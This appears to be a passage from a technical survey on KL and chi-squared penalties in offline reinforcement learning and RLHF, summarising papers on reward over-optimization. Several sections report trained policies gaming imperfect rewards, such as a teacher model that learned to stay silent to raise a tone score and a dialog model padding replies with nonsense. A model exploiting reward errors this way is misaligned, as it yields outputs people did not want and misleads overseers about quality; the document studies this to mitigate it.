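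The only changes to TD3 were the cloning term and rescaling the states. The modified algorithm scored 979 in total over 15 datasets, against 595 for imitation, 764 for CQL and 975 for Fisher-BRC, a more complicated regularized method. CQL's public code gave lower scores than its developers had reported. Training took 39 minutes, compared with over four hours for CQL and over two for Fisher-BRC. Without the cloning term, TD3 did poorly except on some of the random data. Even with it, the finished policies were erratic, and a policy with a good average could still fail badly in some episodes. Policies trained online did not have this problem.

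Squared error works poorly when the data contain several good ways to act. If half the physicians give a dose of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the cloning term alone pulls the actor to 0.5, a dose that nobody gave. Many current methods train generators that can represent both groups. In Hao and colleagues' version, the actor proposes several actions per state. Training pulls the proposals towards the recorded action and pushes them apart, and those with low Q-values repel the others more strongly. Using Q-values in this way raised the success rate in a set of giant mazes to 74%, from 60% when the push depended only on distance.

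### Matching support instead of probabilities

A distance penalty discourages the actor from changing how often it takes familiar actions, even when the data clearly show which one is best. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a behavior policy that acts almost at random. A learned policy that has to match its action probabilities will also act almost at random, even though the data may be enough to learn a much better one.

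In their 2019 paper they proposed to match only the support. The actor may choose any action to which the behavior policy gives at least some small probability ε, as often as it likes, and no others. Suppose there are three actions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior policy's probability | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Critic's estimate | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| True value | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The behavior policy earns about 1.1. An unrestricted actor picks C and earns nothing. If the actor's KL divergence from the behavior policy may not exceed 0.1, it can choose B at most 26% of the time and earn at most about 1.26. A support constraint with ε = 1% rules out C and lets the actor choose B every time and earn 2.

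Loosening the KL limit does not have the same effect. Always choosing B requires a divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.3, and a limit of 2.3 also lets the actor choose C 43% of the time. The limit restricts the total change in probabilities, and an actor that maximizes its critic's estimates will use that change to choose C more often.

The threshold ε involves a trade-off of its own, which Kumar and colleagues express as a bound on the average gap between the learned policy's value and the optimal value:

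γ/(1 − γ)² · [C · δ + ((1 − γ)/γ) · b]

Here C measures how far the allowed policies can move from the data, δ is the critic's error at each backup, and *b* is the loss from ruling out the best policy. Allowing more policies raises C and lowers *b*. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 9,900, so the bound explains the trade-off but is too loose to predict scores.

Support is hard to check when actions are continuous. Kumar and colleagues approximated the check with maximum mean discrepancy, which takes one sample of actions from the actor and one from the data, and compares the similarity within each sample to the similarity between them. With small samples, this measure responds mainly to whether both samples cover the same range. Their method, BEAR, clearly beat batch-constrained Q-learning on data from mediocre policies, and it was the only method they tried that learned from both random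 and near-optimal data. BEAR did worse on the mediocre data when they replaced maximum mean discrepancy with KL divergence, even after careful tuning.

Wu and colleagues did not find this advantage. In their runs, BEAR's constraint was almost never satisfied, so its automatic penalty weight kept growing and BEAR was in effect applying a strong distance penalty. They also briefly tried two measures designed for support matching and saw no clear benefit. Their explanation is that noise in a robot's behavior mostly leads to more varied states, not more varied actions in the same state, so there is little for a support constraint to exploit. They expected that support matching might matter more in contextual bandits, where each situation calls for a single decision with no later steps. RLHF has this form if the whole response counts as one action, and many different responses to a prompt are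 plausible.

### A dialog model trained offline

Researchers applied offline reinforcement learning to language models early on. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) let people chat online with more than 40 dialog models and collected 14,232 pairs of user input and response. They computed rewards from signals such as the user's sentiment, laughter and the length of the conversation, and added a reward for asking questions. They then trained new models offline, which chose from 20,000 words at each step.

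Their method penalized KL divergence from a pretrained dialog model and made the critic's targets pessimistic. To set each target, it evaluated the next step several times with different parts of the network switched off and used the lowest estimate. Wu and colleagues count the KL part as a value penalty. Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the trained models and rated them on five seven-point scales.

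| Training method | Total rating (out of 35) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 11.9 |
| Q-learning with pessimistic targets | 11.1 |
| Batch-constrained choice of words | 10.6 |
| Q-learning with pessimistic targets and KL penalty | 14.0 |
| The same with a smooth maximum | 14.7 |

The KL penalty made the largest difference, while pessimism alone did not raise the ratings. Without the penalty, the model asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 words, many of them nonsense. With the penalty, the model wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

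However, people did not rate the trained models higher in quality than the pretrained one, even though the trained models drew more of the rewarded reactions from users. Jaques and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, which cover only part of what makes a good conversation. The KL penalty limited the damage from optimizing the wrong target but did not supply a better one.

### The formula both fields share

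The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form in both fields. For a single decision, let *p* be the anchor (the policy that the actor has to stay near) and Q the estimated value. The objective is

Σ π(a)Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a))

Define a candidate policy

π\*(a) = p(a) · e^(Q(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p(a) · e^(Q(a)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = β log(π\*(a)/p(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this for Q turns the objective into

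β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore the anchor times e^(value/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. This solves the offline problem for one state when the value comes from a critic and the anchor is the behavior policy. DPO starts from the same formula, with the value coming from a reward model and the reference policy as the anchor. Jaques and colleagues' version for sequences adds the value of later steps, using a smooth maximum instead of the highest estimate.

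Applied to the three actions above, the formula gives these policies:

| β | A | B | C | True value | True value with C ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 15% | 1% | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 73% | 22% | 4% | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 16% | 65% | 0.51 | 1.45 |

As the penalty weakens, true value rises slightly and then collapses, because the exponential favors the action with the largest error. If C is ruled out, weakening the penalty only raises true value.

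In reward-model optimization, the reference policy is a model whose probabilities the developer can compute exactly. In offline reinforcement learning, the behavior policy is usually unknown, so Wu and colleagues had to fit a model to the recorded actions or use samples to estimate the distance between the learned policy and the behavior policy.

### Three distributions

The analogy with offline reinforcement learning can blur three distributions that are separate in language models:

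- *The scorer's training data* determine where the scores are reliable.
- *The reference policy* determines what the KL penalty charges for.
- *Human text* shows what natural language looks like.

All three are distinct in Jaques and colleagues' experiment. The critic learned from the responses of more than 40 models, the penalty measured distance from a single pretrained model, and the human text was the movie dialogue and Reddit conversations used for pretraining. They also tried measuring distance from a weighted average of several models, to keep the policy closer to the data. The total rating with the average was 14.4, compared with 14.7 for the single model, a difference well within the uncertainty.

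A KL penalty can be too lax for some outputs and too strict for others. Suppose a reference policy answers with a poem 30% of the time, but the reward model's training comparisons include no poems. A policy that writes only poems can have a KL divergence of just log(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2, although the reward model was never trained to score them. Suppose the comparisons also include many proofs of a kind that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts. The reward model may score these accurately, but a policy that always writes one has a divergence of at least 13.8.

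Staying close to human text keeps the policy's language readable, as in the dialog experiment, but the reward model can still misjudge a fluent response. Many reward models also learn from comparisons of machine-written responses, so human text may not be what they judge most accurately.

### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, anchor the policy to the reward model's training data instead of the reference policy. They treat the next-token distribution in those data as the behavior policy π_b, and use the support idea from offline reinforcement learning. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), changes the critic's Bellman target to

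- r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)] if π_b(a|s) > 0
- Q_min otherwise

where Q_min is at or below the lowest possible return. To estimate π_b, the reward model keeps its original language-model output and learns to predict the next token in its training responses while it learns to score them. A token counts as supported if its predicted probability exceeds 0.0001.

The recursion carries the penalty back to earlier tokens. Suppose a partial response will end with a score of 4 if the policy continues with supported tokens, but the policy currently has a 50% chance of writing an unsupported one. With Q_min = −15 and no discounting, the partial response is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−15) = −5.5, so training also discourages the tokens that led to it. Once the policy stops writing the unsupported token, its value returns to 4.

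Dai and colleagues prove that a policy restricted to supported tokens gets the same values as under the ordinary target, so the penalty does not affect it. A KL penalty, by contrast, penalizes every change in probability. Dai and colleagues also prove that the policy improves at each update until it is the best supported policy, but the proof assumes exact values, whereas BSPO in practice uses a learned critic with PPO.

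BSPO, which treats every unfamiliar token as the worst possible, closely resembles methods in offline reinforcement learning. *Q-Transformer* (2023) pushes the values of unlikely actions towards zero, the lowest possible return in its tasks, because CQL can push them to impossible negative values. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) also uses a two-case target, but it raises the values of unfamiliar actions that seem beneficial.

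Dai and colleagues tested whether support predicts the proxy reward model's accuracy. They paired responses from ordinary PPO runs with the starting model's responses to the same prompts, then measured how often the proxy agreed with a gold model about which was better. The proxy agreed 75.91% of the time when every token in the PPO response was supported, about as often as on its test set, but 58.10% of the time, not far above chance, when at least one token was unsupported. Two repetitions gave 71.56% against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%.

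This is some of the most direct evidence for premise 2 in language models, but other causes may contribute to the gap. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had also had more time to find the proxy's particular mistakes. Long responses are also more likely to contain an unsupported token, and PPO's responses grew towards the maximum length. If one token in a thousand is unsupported, about 10% of 100-token responses and 39% of 500-token responses contain at least one.

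In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled 30,000 comparisons. Proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters learned from these labels, and Alpaca-7B was the starting policy. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with five baselines:

- PPO without a KL penalty
- PPO with one
- constrained PPO, which holds the proxy score near the level at which the gold score peaked in trial runs
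- an ensemble of four reward models with a variance penalty
- the same ensemble with the worst-case score

Most of the baselines overoptimized. With BSPO, the proxy and gold scores both kept rising, and BSPO had the highest gold score with all three proxies. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose steeply in the runs that overoptimized and stayed low under BSPO.

Policies trained with KL penalties of several strengths improved steadily only near the starting policy, while BSPO's gold score kept rising at larger KL distances. Distance from the reference policy was therefore not harmful as long as the policy used tokens that the reward model had learned to evaluate. The published algorithm can also include a KL penalty, so developers can use both.

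BSPO worked well with support thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001. Improvement was slower at 0.001, which probably excluded useful tokens, and at 0.0000001, which probably admitted bad ones. BSPO still outperformed the baselines when Dai and colleagues corrupted 15% of the labels.

All these results depend on a gold model, so Dai and colleagues also ran one test without one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback's preferences and used GPT-4o as a stand-in for human judges. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each policy's responses to the starting model's.

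| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The order is the same as with the gold model, so the gold model's errors are less likely to have produced the result. But GPT-4o and a reward model can share preferences that people don't have, and two checkpoints are too few to rule out a later decline for BSPO.

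BSPO cannot correct a wrong target, since flattering words that are common in the comparisons count as supported. Dai and colleagues point out that a prompt unlike any in the reward model's data may have no supported response. Because the method checks support one token at a time, a policy can still combine familiar tokens into an unfamiliar response. For example, a list of 200 items could pass because each item is plausible after the one before it, even if no answer in the comparisons had more than ten.

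## How close to human text must an RLHF policy stay?

Research on offline reinforcement learning suggests that a policy should stay where the model scoring it has training data. To predict how far an RLHF policy can safely move, a developer would need to know how large the reward model's errors are on ordinary responses, how fast they grow on rarer ones, and how much true quality could improve. The developer would also need a suitable measure of distance. KL divergence, the usual choice, measures distance from the reference policy, not from human text or the reward model's training data.

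### How much error a KL budget allows

Let X be the reward model's error on a response, and suppose it averages zero under the reference policy. The highest objective that any policy can achieve under a KL penalty with coefficient β is β log Z, where Z is the average of e^(value/β) under the reference policy. With X as the value, this means that every policy π satisfies

E_π[X] − β · KL ≤ β log E_ref[e^(X/β)]

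The error is called sub-Gaussian with scale σ if the average on the right is never larger than it would be for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, which is e^(σ²/(2β²)). In that case

E_π[X] ≤ β · KL + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β, and the right side is smallest at β = σ/√(2 · KL). The average error under the policy is therefore at most

σ√(2 · KL)

Best-of-n sampling provides a check. If the scores are pure Gaussian noise with σ = 1, the average error of the highest-scoring sample is the expected maximum of n draws from that noise.

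| Responses drawn (n) | KL | Bound | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 4.05 | 3.85 |

The bound is close to the actual error, and it is exact when the policy shifts a Gaussian error upward without changing its spread.

Subtracting the bound from the rise in proxy score shows how much of the rise must be real. In the example with a hundred well-measured options, the winner's estimate was 3.55 and the bound was 2.69, so the winner's true value had to average at least 3.55 − 2.69 = 0.86. The actual average was 1.77.

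The right σ is hard to find. When ten of the hundred options were unsupported, the errors had an overall standard deviation of 1.34. Using that as σ would give a bound of 3.6, but the winner's estimate was too high by about 4.2. The largest errors come mostly from the unsupported options, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3, so σ must be 3, which raises the bound to 8.1.

A developer could estimate σ by having people check the reward model's scores on a sample of reference responses. But a policy with a KL of 10 can put all its probability on responses that the reference policy writes once in 22,000 attempts, or once in 485 million at a KL of 20. A sample of 10,000 responses would probably contain none of them, so people checking it would learn little about the errors such a policy could exploit.

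The best-of-n curve fitted by Gao and colleagues suggests that errors grow on rarer responses. The term that lowers the gold score, βd², is proportional to KL, while the bound for a fixed σ grows only as √KL. If the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, the gap between the two scores eventually widens faster than a fixed σ would allow.

### Errors with heavy tails

No σ is large enough for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. The average of e^(X/β) is then infinite for every β, so the bound gives no finite limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors a policy can reach any average proxy score with a KL as close to zero as we like.

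For example, suppose that under the reference policy an error exceeds *t* with probability 1/t³. A policy can behave like the reference policy most of the time but, with probability 10/t, pick a response whose error exceeds *t*. This raises the average error by more than 10 for each *t* in the table.

| Error threshold *t* | Reference policy's probability | New policy's probability | KL | Chi-squared divergence |
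|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |

KL multiplies the logarithm of the probability ratio by how often the policy picks these high-error responses. As *t* grows, the policy picks them less often and the logarithm rises only slowly, so the KL shrinks. The average error doesn't shrink with it, because the errors get larger as they get rarer.

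Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings of tokens had a heavy tail. The high-scoring text they found by gradient search would not help a policy exploit the KL penalty, because writing it 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

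This is reassuring for the two open reward models they tested, though a sample of 16,000 can't show what happens at a KL much above 10. Their positive result for light tails also assumes that error is independent of true quality, which they think is false in practice. However, their negative result proves only that the bad policies exist, not that training would find them, and a developer can rule them out by capping the reward.

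If the errors do have power-law tails, the safe distance may be very short. Keeping a fraction *f* of the reference policy's responses gives a KL of log(1/f). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests a limit of the top 14% for a correlation of 0.99, which is a KL of 2.0. For a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49%, a KL of only 0.7. Safely selecting the top 1%, a KL of 4.6, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

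### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared change in probability ratio:

χ² = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²]

It leads to a bound that works for any error with a finite variance. If X averages zero under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[X] = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1) · X] ≤ σ√χ²

where σ is now just the standard deviation. In the heavy-tailed example, the divergence grows as the policy moves to rarer and larger errors, so a limit on it would stop the policy. The disadvantage is that the bound is loose for well-behaved errors. For best-of-100, χ² is about 49 and the bound is 7.0, against an actual error of 2.51 in the Gaussian case.

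*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* builds this divergence into DPO. If z is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), DPO's implicit reward is β log z plus a constant for each prompt. The paper's method, χ²-preference optimization, penalizes a mixture of KL and chi-squared divergence, which changes the implicit reward to

r(x, y) = β(z + log z) + c(x)

The extra z term matters most for overrated responses. Suppose β = 1 and one response keeps the probability it had under the reference policy. If another response scores 10 points higher, DPO's formula makes it about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while the new formula makes it just under nine times as likely.

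The method's guarantee depends only on single-policy coverage, and the average coverage ratio it uses equals 1 + χ². But the proof assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, the paper proves that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee of this kind.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a similar rule from the correlation *r* between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Suppose both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. The proxy then equals *r* times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Applying the chi-squared bound to the remainder gives

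true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

The table applies this to best-of-n with Gaussian rewards and a correlation of 0.8. The fourth column replaces √χ² with √(2 · KL), which is valid here because the remainder is Gaussian.

| n | KL | True gain guaranteed by χ² | True gain guaranteed by KL | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
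| 20 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 3.6 | none | 1.12 | 2.01 |

A developer who trusted only the chi-squared guarantee would stop at about five draws, although true quality keeps rising far beyond that. For the same correlation, the safe distance therefore varies greatly with what the developer assumes about the tails.

The penalty suggested by the bound is √χ² multiplied by σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same rule. The multiplier is 0.6σ at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.31σ at 0.95, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

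Laidlaw and colleagues trained RLHF policies with KL and chi-squared penalties at several strengths and scored them with a gold reward model. The reference policy scored 16.37, and a policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. They chose the best strength for each penalty using the gold score, which a real developer would not have.

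The choice of penalty mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes patients, policies that chose almost the same doses as the reference policy could still lead to very different glucose levels. Penalizing KL between the action probabilities didn't improve on the reference policy at any strength. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, which also account for the states a policy reaches, achieved most of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

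They call the resemblance to offline reinforcement learning superficial, because the offline problem is missing data and theirs is a wrong reward. But their inequality applies to both estimation error and a wrong target, provided that the correlation under the reference policy is known.

### Distance from a model of human text

A policy may stay close to a model trained on human text and still be far from anything people would write. Suppose a careful teacher never insults a student, but a model of the teacher does so once in a thousand lessons because its training data can't rule it out. A policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the teacher, because it sometimes does something the teacher never does.

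*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves that this gap can matter even for an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that imitates people, another imitates them in the same way until some new event occurs and then maximizes reward. Both fit all past data equally well, so the data can't lower the second program's weight relative to the first.

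If the switch adds 30 bits to the program, the imitator gives the switching programs at least about 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the originals. A policy that maximizes reward after the event therefore has a KL of at most about 30 × log 2 ≈ 21 nats from the imitator. More human data make simple new events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extremely slowly.

They also tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy, trained with reinforcement learning, played a teacher, and the original model played the student. The teacher earned reward when another network rated the student's replies as positive in tone. They capped the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 over an episode of 256 tokens.

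With a KL budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. Each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and added 0.5 to the reward, and the teacher's silence let more of these replies fit into an episode. Most of the KL came from the first few silences, because after several empty turns the original model was also likely to produce more. With a budget of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-budget teacher's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-budget teacher's in 85%.

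A KL of 10 corresponds to a pattern that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers ignore students even that often, so the policy was probably further from human behavior than from the original model. When they lengthened the episodes without raising the KL budget, the policy was silent about as often or more often. A small average KL per token therefore doesn't ensure humanlike behavior in a long conversation.

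This experiment shows that a policy can exploit a repetitive pattern that increases KL only at the start. It does not establish the full theory. Silence was simple for reasons unrelated to the theorem, the reward function was a poor one, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four runs with a KL budget of 10 because it had not learned to earn enough reward.

Their proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the person. The remaining probability goes to asking for help. With high probability, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real person would, so a limit on KL divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. Barla and colleagues' combination of preference-trained policies also takes the lowest probability, but the ideal version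 of the imitator can't be computed in practice.

### Penalty strength in offline reinforcement learning

*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives some of the best evidence that offline experiments have not found one penalty strength that works everywhere. Such a value might have been a reasonable starting point for RLHF. The paper's method, ReBRAC, extends TD3+BC with changes such as deeper networks and a second penalty in the critic's target. For both methods, the researchers tuned the actor's penalty for departing from recorded actions separately on each dataset. Both methods rescale the Q-values, so the coefficients are comparable.

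| Robot and data | Best coefficient, ReBRAC | Best coefficient, TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre policy | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Walker2d, mediocre policy | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.01 | 0.05 |

ReBRAC's best coefficient for the pull toward the data varies a hundredfold on Hopper alone. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the best pull is stronger for expert data than for mediocre data, as we might expect when the data are narrower, but on Walker2d it is weaker. On HalfCheetah's expert data, TD3+BC needs a pull 40 times as strong as ReBRAC's. On image-based tasks with a humanoid robot, ReBRAC's best coefficient was 1.0 for all five datasets.

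On 11 of the 30 robot and hand-manipulation datasets, ReBRAC's best penalty strength was at one end of the range searched, so the true optimum may vary even more. Removing the penalty from the actor lowered the average score from 72.2 to 11.4, while removing it from the critic lowered the score only to 71.5.

Tuning also required access to the real task. On the walking and running robots, a randomly chosen ReBRAC setting scored 62.0 on average, and the best of ten scored 75.6. The equivalent in RLHF would be to train ten policies and have people judge each one.

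A stronger penalty does not always keep actions closer to the data. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied CQL's penalty coefficient on a task where a robot arm moves two cubes. They measured the share of actions that fell outside the region containing 95% of an imitator's actions. This share was smallest at a coefficient of 2, but the robot succeeded most often at 10. Above 10, success declined and the share stopped falling consistently, perhaps because the penalty lowered all the values and left the critic less able to distinguish between actions. CQL penalizes the critic's values, not the policy's distance from the data, so this is only indirect evidence about a KL penalty.

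Lin and colleagues instead apply best-of-n to actions, with a critic picking from an imitator's proposals. With implicit Q-learning's critic, this raised the average success rate over 30 tasks from 48% to 68%. It also limits KL by construction (to at most 2.5 for 32 proposals), and the user can change the number of proposals without retraining.

Theory suggests why the effects of penalty strength and data coverage are hard to separate. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) measures coverage for the policy that is optimal under the KL penalty, so the required coverage depends on the penalty's strength, β. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, that policy can make an action at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does, which is about 7.4 times for β = 0.5 and 22,000 times for β = 0.1. Coverage is always finite if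 the reference policy also collected the data, but data collected by another policy may not include every action that the reference policy can take.

Without pessimism, the bound on the number of records needed grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, and the exponent also grows with the square of the number of steps. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty removes the exponential factor. This fits the view that a KL penalty and pessimism serve different purposes. The results are upper bounds on the data needed to do well on the penalized objective in tabular problems with finitely many states, so they don't prove that a weak KL penalty requires that much data in a language model.

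### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

The most direct prediction for RLHF comes from Aouad and colleagues, who relate the KL budget K to the number of comparisons M. In their model, the true quality of each possible response is an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a random fraction *p* of all responses relevant. They prove that no policy can improve on the reference policy by more than

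σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit is the earlier KL bound, applied to true quality instead of error. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

They conclude that the KL budget should grow roughly as log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the two limits are equal at a KL of about 6.4. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this value by 2.3. But nobody has measured p for a real dataset, and a tenfold error in p would also shift this value by 2.3. Their matching construction, which shows that policies can come close to the limit, uses a multiple of √M instead of M, so additional data has half the effect.

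The formula levels off when K exceeds the second limit but does not predict a decline, so the warning that a larger budget risks overoptimization comes from experiments like those of Gao and colleagues.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained 57.1%. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M when the labels had no noise.

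These fits are good evidence that the achievable gain grows very slowly with more comparisons. They support the KL rule less strongly, because they concern the height of the peak and not the KL at which it occurs. The same language model both wrote the compared responses and served as the reference policy, so distance from the reference and distance from the reward model's data were almost the same. Aouad and colleagues leave trained policies and human preferences to future work.

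### Rewards that a program can check

Developers who train models on mathematics or programming often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, and they differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO, the dominant algorithm and the one behind DeepSeek-R1, includes a KL penalty, but some researchers have argued since 2025 that the penalty is too conservative for long reasoning and should be dropped. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) still describes it as common.

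If the checker is always right, the error X is zero, so a policy can't gain from error at any KL. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy is right with probability *p*. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to its correct answers, which has a KL of log(1/p). This is 3.0 for a problem that the reference policy solves 5% of the time, and 6.9 for one it solves 0.1% of the time. If the penalty keeps the policy closer than this, the policy will still get some answers wrong.

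For the 5% problem, the best penalized policy is correct 12.5% of the time with β = 1, 74% with β = 0.25 and 99.9% with β = 0.1. The right distance therefore depends on the problem. A single KL limit for the whole training set would be too loose for the easy problems or too tight for the hard ones.

Checkers also make mistakes. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes work in which systematic false positives made training collapse in ways that the overall error rate did not predict. This is consistent with the bounds, which depend on how errors are distributed over the responses a policy can reach. The paper also cites Shenfeld and colleagues' argument that online reinforcement learning makes models forget less than fine-tuning on examples does, because it stays closer to the original model in KL. If so, staying close helps limit forgetting even when the reward is perfect.

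The KL penalty can also help when no program can check the answer. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), models trained in these domains tended to stop writing out their reasoning, and a larger KL coefficient helped keep it at a reasonable length.

Distance from the original reference policy may not be the right quantity to limit, because the path a policy takes during training can also matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy. If every stage reached its optimum, the policy after *i* stages would be proportional to the original reference policy times e^(i · r/β), the same result as keeping the original reference and dividing β by *i*. In practice, resetting the reference worked better than lowering β, whether β was lowered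 from the start or in stages. The paper's explanation is that each new reference keeps the policy near a region where the reward model had already worked well.

### Which predictions carry over

The KL and chi-squared bounds are facts about probability distributions, so they apply in the same way to a critic's errors over actions and a reward model's errors over responses. Using them requires knowing how large the errors are under the anchor, and offline RL research has no better way than RLHF to measure errors on responses that the anchor almost never produces.

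Several predictions about the direction of effects also hold. A more accurate scorer should allow a weaker penalty, as Coste and colleagues found when they replaced a single reward model with a penalized ensemble. More relevant data should let the policy move further, as the scaling law also implies. An anchor tied to the scorer's data should allow more distance from the reference policy, as it did in the BSPO experiments. The offline results give less guidance on whether narrower data require a stronger penalty, since the Walker2d results showed the opposite.

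No single KL coefficient or limit works across all settings. The coefficient β depends on the scale of the reward, so if every score doubles, β must double to give the same policy. The KL divergence itself doesn't depend on reward scale, but it adds up over tokens. An average drift of 0.01 per token gives a total of 1 for a 100-token answer and 10 for a 1,000-token one, whereas a robot's policy is usually compared with the data one action at a time. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning also need different KL limits, even with the same reward model. To find a limit for a particular model, a developer has to train to several distances and evaluate the results at each with human raters or a trustworthy test.
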